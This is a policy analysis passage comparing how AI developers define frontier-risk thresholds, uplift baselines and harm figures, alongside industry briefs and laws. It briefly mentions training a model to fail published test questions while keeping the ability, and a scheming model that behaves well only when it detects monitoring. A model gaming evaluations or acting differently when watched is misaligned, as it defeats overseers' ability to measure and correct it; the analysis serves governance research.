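
Another argument against exact wording is that if a threshold depends on a published set of questions, a developer could train its model to refuse or fail those questions without removing the underlying ability. xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions would be particularly easy to meet this way, although xAI keeps its questions private.

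Stelling and colleagues warn that public scores may encourage companies to write impressive commitments for the sake of their reputation. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third of the twelve reviewed. G42 may simply have followed good advice, but a company will probably score well if its reviewer helped write its policy.

The risk of training to the test is a good reason to keep test questions secret, but not to leave "novice" undefined, because training a model doesn't change who counts as a novice.

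It is also reasonable to keep dangerous details secret, but companies have found ways to be exact without publishing everything. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic kept a list of the weapons-related abilities that concerned it. According to the Future of Life Institute, it shared this list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. These organisations could compare a model's abilities with the list, but the public had to hope that one of them would speak up if Anthropic ignored it.

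xAI went further and published an outline of the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, marking points where safeguards could interrupt them. It named expert bodies involved in the work, including SecureBio and RAND. Stelling and colleagues praised this outline, and their criteria allow companies to remove dangerous details from such documents. xAI's example weakens the claim that nothing useful is safe to publish, though other companies may have scenarios that are harder to summarise harmlessly.

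### Wrong numbers and honest adjectives

A wrong number can be worse than a qualitative term. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, even perfect plans could not have reached the fivefold cut-off. If Anthropic had written that cut-off and that trial into its policy, reviewers would probably have given it a better mark for numerical thresholds, but no model could ever have reached the threshold. The policy instead used the phrase "significantly help", which left Anthropic free to act on an uplift of 2.53.

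The reviews provide little evidence against this argument, because neither tested whether the thresholds were set at the right level. But the outcome also depended on Anthropic's caution. A less careful company could have cited the same phrase to justify deciding that 2.53 was not significant.

A company could avoid much of the danger by making a number sufficient but not necessary for crossing the threshold. For example, a framework could specify that tripling a novice's chance of success always counts as significant help, and that smaller increases may count too. If the number were too high, the company could not use it as an excuse, because it would still have to judge smaller increases. If the number were too low, the company would apply some unnecessary safeguards until it revised the policy. Outsiders could prove in at least some cases that a model had crossed the threshold, provided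 that someone ran a large enough trial.

### Terms that companies could define now

Several undefined terms already have a usable definition in another company's framework, or in an older or different part of the same company's.

| Term left open | Definition already written | What would still be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's "severe scale" | xAI: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | How likely the harm must be |
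| Google DeepMind's "historical rates" | Google DeepMind, version 2.0: the rates of 2020 to 2024 | How to measure AI progress |
| Meta's "moderate skill actors" | Amazon, for cyberattacks: for example, undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations | The equivalent for biology and chemistry |
| Anthropic's baseline for known weapons | Anthropic, for novel weapons: for example, only the AI models of 2023 | Which other tools people have |
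| OpenAI's "reasonably hardened" | Meta's first framework: for example, all updates installed and multi-factor login | Whether anyone is watching the network |

The 54% composite takes the best company's mark for each criterion, so it doesn't include any improvement a company might make by combining OpenAI's baseline with Amazon's description of an attacker and xAI's figure for harm.

Each definition would take about a sentence and no new research, but the developer would lose some discretion. If Google DeepMind adopted xAI's figure, it could no longer argue that an attack likely to kill 300 people was below "severe scale". Developers may leave such terms undefined partly to keep that discretion, although outsiders could not tell whether a company was doing this or was just slow to edit its policy.

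"Significant" and "meaningful" take more work to define, because putting a number on either requires both a measure and a trial. Giving examples would take much less work, and OpenAI could copy the ones it has already written for its governance document into the Preparedness Framework.

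## Do developers mean the same thing, and have shared definitions helped?

Developers can usefully borrow each other's definitions only if their thresholds describe roughly the same danger. One way to check is to apply several thresholds to an imaginary model whose effects are known exactly.

Suppose a biology graduate with a modest budget tries to make and deploy a known weapon that could kill thousands of people. The graduate has a 10% chance of completing one especially hard step without AI and a 30% chance with a developer's model. The model doesn't help with the other steps, and the graduate has a 5% chance of completing all of those. The chance of completing the whole project therefore rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. Specialists complete the hard step 80% of the time without the model and 82% with it. A rival company already sells an equally helpful model.

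### One model under four thresholds

| Framework | For crossing | Against crossing | Most natural answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | The graduate fits the example, and the chance of success triples | With no stated baseline, the rival's model might cancel out the help | Over |
| OpenAI, High | The graduate is a "novice", and the 2021 baseline excludes the rival's model | The model hardly "enables" someone who still fails 985 times in 1,000 | Not over |
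| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | The graduate has few resources, and the baseline excludes the rival's model | The "reference scenarios" are secret | No answer |
| Meta, outcome CB 1 | The graduate has moderate skill, and the baseline excludes the rival's model | The graduate still does far worse than specialists, so the bottleneck remains | Not over |

Anthropic's threshold requires only that a model "significantly help", and a person can get significant help with a project that will probably fail. It is harder to say whether a model meets the threshold when a rival's model could give the same help. In ordinary English, a doctor helps a patient even if another doctor next door could have done the same. Another part of the policy supports this reading, because Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk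 from other companies' models. Anthropic takes rivals into account later, when it decides whether to go ahead despite the risk.

Whether the model meets OpenAI's threshold depends on which part of the definition a reader emphasises. A tripled chance could easily count as "meaningful counterfactual assistance", but the assistance also has to enable novices to create a weapon. OpenAI might treat the model as High anyway, because it would not know the true probabilities and might be unable to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

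Google DeepMind's framework sets no minimum for "uplift", so the model would probably be over the threshold if the company's scenarios include this weapon. Outsiders can't check whether they include it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, found that the framework had improved but still relied on internal judgement and had limited external accountability.

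The model's small effect on specialists doesn't change any of these answers. It matters for the higher thresholds on novel weapons, which this model would not reach.

Other changes to the example would affect only some of the companies' answers. If the graduate had several million dollars, Google DeepMind's threshold would probably no longer apply, but the other three answers would stay the same. If the model raised the chance of completing the hard step to 90%, above the specialists' rate, it would probably cross Meta's threshold. Whether it crossed OpenAI's would still be doubtful, because the graduate would fail at the whole project more than 95% of the time.

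Companies outside this group of four describe the same graduate in still other ways. In the 2025 frameworks that METR compared, Microsoft gives someone with a STEM education as an example of a "medium-skilled" actor and has a separate level for low-skilled actors. G42's threshold concerns a person with "only introductory biology experience", which, read strictly, would exclude a biology graduate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert be able to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, so a 1.5% chance of success would clearly not meet it.

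*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a stricter standard from the UK government, which recommended thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. In the example above, observers could still disagree about at least three of the four thresholds, even with far better information than any real trial could give them.

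### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed on

The Frontier Model Forum's first brief on thresholds, from February 2025, gave the industry a common vocabulary for kinds of threshold. It described compute, risk, capability and outcome-based thresholds. To set an outcome-based threshold, a developer starts from an intolerable result and assesses whether a model could help bring it about. The Forum cites Meta's framework as an example. It argued that setting thresholds in advance makes decisions less ad hoc and companies more accountable, but it did not propose wording for any particular threshold or say how companies might combine the different kinds.

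In May, the Forum found that six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) used "slight variations" on one core threshold for biology. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly enable people "with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats", compared with other available resources.

| Part | Shared wording | What each company still decides |
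|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with "limited scientific expertise" | How limited, and whether to add a threshold for experts |
| Degree of help | "significantly enabling" | How much is significant |
| Baseline | "other available resources" | Which year's resources, and whether they include AI models |
| Task | Obtain, produce or deploy | Whether help with one of these is enough |
| Resulting harm | None given | How many deaths or how much damage |
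| Evidence | Several kinds of test, weighed together | Which combination of results is enough |

The members agreed on the threat in general terms, and they agreed that a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed the threshold. The second point is useful because a company that cited one reassuring result would depart from what its own industry body calls best practice. But the agreement doesn't resolve any of the hard cases.

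For the imaginary model, the result under the shared wording can even differ from the result under some members' own thresholds. If "other available resources" includes the rival's model, the new model adds nothing and stays below the threshold. OpenAI's 2021 baseline excludes the rival's model, so under OpenAI's wording the graduate's chances have tripled.

Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum describes the same threshold more broadly, as help that meaningfully reduces the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skill actors traditionally need. A model that let a graduate finish in one year instead of two, with the same chance of success, would fit this description because it saves time, but arguably not the main one, because it enables nothing that was impossible before.

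Members' wording also varied more than the Forum suggested. Google DeepMind's threshold at the time described a "low-resourced actor", and the wording the Forum quoted did not mention expertise. The Forum's formula replaced low resources with limited expertise, which is a different attribute.

### What changed afterwards

The companies' frameworks have become more alike in one respect since the brief. Meta has joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind in excluding general-purpose or generative AI from its baseline. But neither the Forum nor Meta has credited the brief for this, and the brief left the choice of baseline open.

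In other respects, the companies' wording diverged. Four months after the brief, Google DeepMind replaced "significantly assist" with "uplift", and a "mass casualty event" with harm "at severe scale". Neither description of the harm has an exact boundary, but "mass casualty event" at least makes clear that the harm is measured in people.

The Forum recorded that Anthropic compared attackers with full access to a model against attackers with only the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Its threshold for known weapons no longer includes any of these assumptions.

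The loss of the time limit matters in particular, because none of the four current thresholds in the example has one. A determined graduate with five years could train as a specialist and might then need little help from a model, while one with only a month might not succeed even with excellent advice. Two companies could both claim to measure help for novices but reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because one tests people for two days and the other for eight weeks.

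Microsoft argues in its framework that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding of the risks is still developing. That is a good reason for a company to interpret its threshold differently for a chatbot and a protein-design tool, but a weaker reason for two companies to interpret the same words differently for similar chatbots.

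METR (2025) has tried to standardise the documents themselves with a template safety framework that any company may copy. The template, updated in August 2025, is based mainly on the EU's code of practice and contains example language and placeholders for the company to fill in. It makes frameworks easier to compare section by section, but two companies could use identical headings and still mean different things by "significant".

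### What the law defines

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a legal rule about wording. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers for each systemic risk, at least partly in terms of what models can do, and to include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

Pistillo notes that an earlier draft of the code asked companies, where possible, to define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". That would have directly addressed the problem in the example. Measure 4.1 of the final code, as METR quotes it, requires each company's tiers to be measurable but doesn't require them to be comparable with other companies' tiers.

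"Measurable" is itself open to interpretation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet the code and California's SB 53, calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds" and says that its weapons tiers quantify what models can do. Yet the weapons tier for novices repeats "meaningful counterfactual assistance", with no number. OpenAI could reply that a trial can measure assistance, and that its tests have scores it set in advance. If that is enough, nearly any uplift threshold is measurable, including ones that different people would apply differently.

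The code's requirement for a tier that has not yet been reached has more effect. OpenAI's governance framework has three cyber tiers, and the highest restates the Critical threshold that Astra met in September 2026. On a plain reading, OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier for Astra to comply. The requirement stops a company from running out of thresholds, though the new tier could be only slightly harder to reach than the current highest.

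California's SB 53 is a transparency law and prescribes no thresholds. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, describes the catastrophic risks the law covers as attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous crime such as cyberattacks, and loss of control. ARI objects that "mere transparency is insufficient". The law may not make developers' wording more precise, because a company could apparently comply by explaining that its experts decide case by case what is significant.

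The clearest numbers in these legal texts concern harm. OpenAI's document for SB 53 covers models that "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or "materially enabled". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

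These definitions settle some questions that the voluntary frameworks leave open, such as whether deaths from several attacks can be added up. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the deaths must come from a single incident, so ten separate attacks that each killed 20 people would not count, even though they killed 200 in total.

These casualty figures don't settle how much help is too much. Suppose the graduate's weapon would kill 80 people rather than thousands. The harm would be above OpenAI's figure of 50 and below the 100 in New York's original bill, unless enough survivors were seriously injured. Counting casualties is enough to establish that, but someone would still have to decide whether raising the chance of success from 0.5% to 1.5% is a "material" contribution.

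### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept their voluntary frameworks and written separate documents for regulators. OpenAI says its two documents overlap, and that it will use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices exceed the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and said then that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or otherwise differ from it.

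The voluntary documents go further in some ways, but not all. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, but its current voluntary policy has no separate threshold for any of them.

The documents can also define the same level differently. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't mention an attacker, but the matching tier in the governance framework refers to "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A model that removed a bottleneck for a large criminal network but gave small groups little help could meet the High threshold and still fall below the matching tier.

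In another case, the legal document is more informative because it gives an example of a safety margin, OpenAI's precautionary rule, that is missing from the Preparedness Framework. To know what OpenAI means by a threshold, readers therefore have to read both documents and work out which applies.

### A standard list of component skills

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, proposed replacing company-specific thresholds with a standard list of "precursory capabilities". Pistillo describes these as "but for" skills, meaning the smaller skills without which a model could not do something dangerous.

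Under the proposal, experts would first agree on which high-impact capabilities matter, then break each one into the skills that lead to it. A standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would publish the list, and companies would adopt it by reference. Each company would then choose which skills trigger safeguards and commit to those safeguards in advance. If a model had one of the skills, the company would also need a safety case showing that the system was safe anyway.

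Pistillo's main example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The idea suits scheming well because, for instance, a model that can't tell when people are monitoring it will struggle to behave well only at those times. Testers could look for the ability to detect monitoring long before a model could reliably deceive anyone, and two companies that reported finding it would mean roughly the same thing.

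It suits biological weapons less well, because a person does part of the work. In the graduate example, the model helped with only one step, and the graduate had to manage the rest. A model could lack almost any particular skill and still be dangerous if its user had that skill or could get it from a textbook or a colleague. Few of the model's skills are therefore essential in the "but for" sense.

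The Forum's May brief contains something close to a first list for biology. It names five tasks that may indicate a model has crossed the shared threshold: developing ideas for a threat, acquiring materials and equipment, designing and formulating a weapon, releasing it, and carrying out biological research autonomously. Testers can use the list to decide what to test. But the Forum asks whether a model can do each task "significantly better" than other baseline resources can, so testers have to judge what is significant five times instead of once. A standard list would also need to set a pass mark for each task.

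Pistillo discusses the objections that people may not understand AI capabilities well enough to write an accurate list, that experts may never agree on one, and that new models could soon make it outdated. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, so one begun in December 2023, when OpenAI published its first framework, would be finished about now. Anthropic has revised its policy five times in 2026 alone. Companies might more easily agree on a fuller definition of a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance".

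Pistillo replies that companies could start with the skills they already agree on and work through the Frontier Model Forum, leaving standards bodies to refine the result later. In computing, an industry consortium developed a way to measure servers' energy efficiency that later became part of an international standard. This precedent suggests that companies could move quickly, but electricity use has an agreed unit, unlike help with making a weapon. The Forum's own record suggests the same difficulty. It was able to publish its biology brief just three months after its general one partly because it left "significant" undefined.

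### Would companies settle on the weakest version?

Another objection to uniform wording is that companies might agree only on the least demanding version. Suppose six companies must agree on how large an increase in a novice's chance of success should always count as significant, and their preferred minimums are 1.5, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times. The shared minimum will be 5 times, because that is the only increase on the list that all six accept as significant. The imaginary model, which triples the graduate's chances, would meet the minimums of four companies but not the shared one.

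The companies with stricter rules could keep them, but they would take on burdens that the agreed standard didn't require, and a competitor could describe a fourfold increase as within industry norms.

The Forum's brief offers some support for this worry. Several members had thresholds for help to trained experts, but the Forum found "full consensus" only on low-skilled actors and left experts out of the core threshold. It also recommended using that threshold mainly to decide on further assessments or safeguards. However, the members did not choose the weakest option for every part. The shared wording covers help to "obtain, produce, or deploy" a threat, which is broader than Amazon's requirement that a novice be able to produce and deploy one.

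Anthropic sees the opposite danger. Its policy recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, "to avoid a race to the bottom". If each country or company sets its own standard, the loosest one can attract developers or give them an excuse to lower their own. Both dangers are real, and which is greater probably depends on who writes the common rule. A rule that every developer must approve is more likely to be weak than one written by a regulator or an independent body. Anthropic suggests that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

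Companies could also agree on how to report uplift before they agree on how much is acceptable. For the imaginary model, each would report that the graduate's chance of success rises from 10% to 30% on the hard step and from 0.5% to 1.5% overall, and that the gain over the rival's model is zero. They would have to use the same kind of participant, the same time limit and the same baselines, and real estimates would have wide margins of error. But no company would have to accept another's cut-off, and outsiders could see when two companies made different decisions about the same amount of help.
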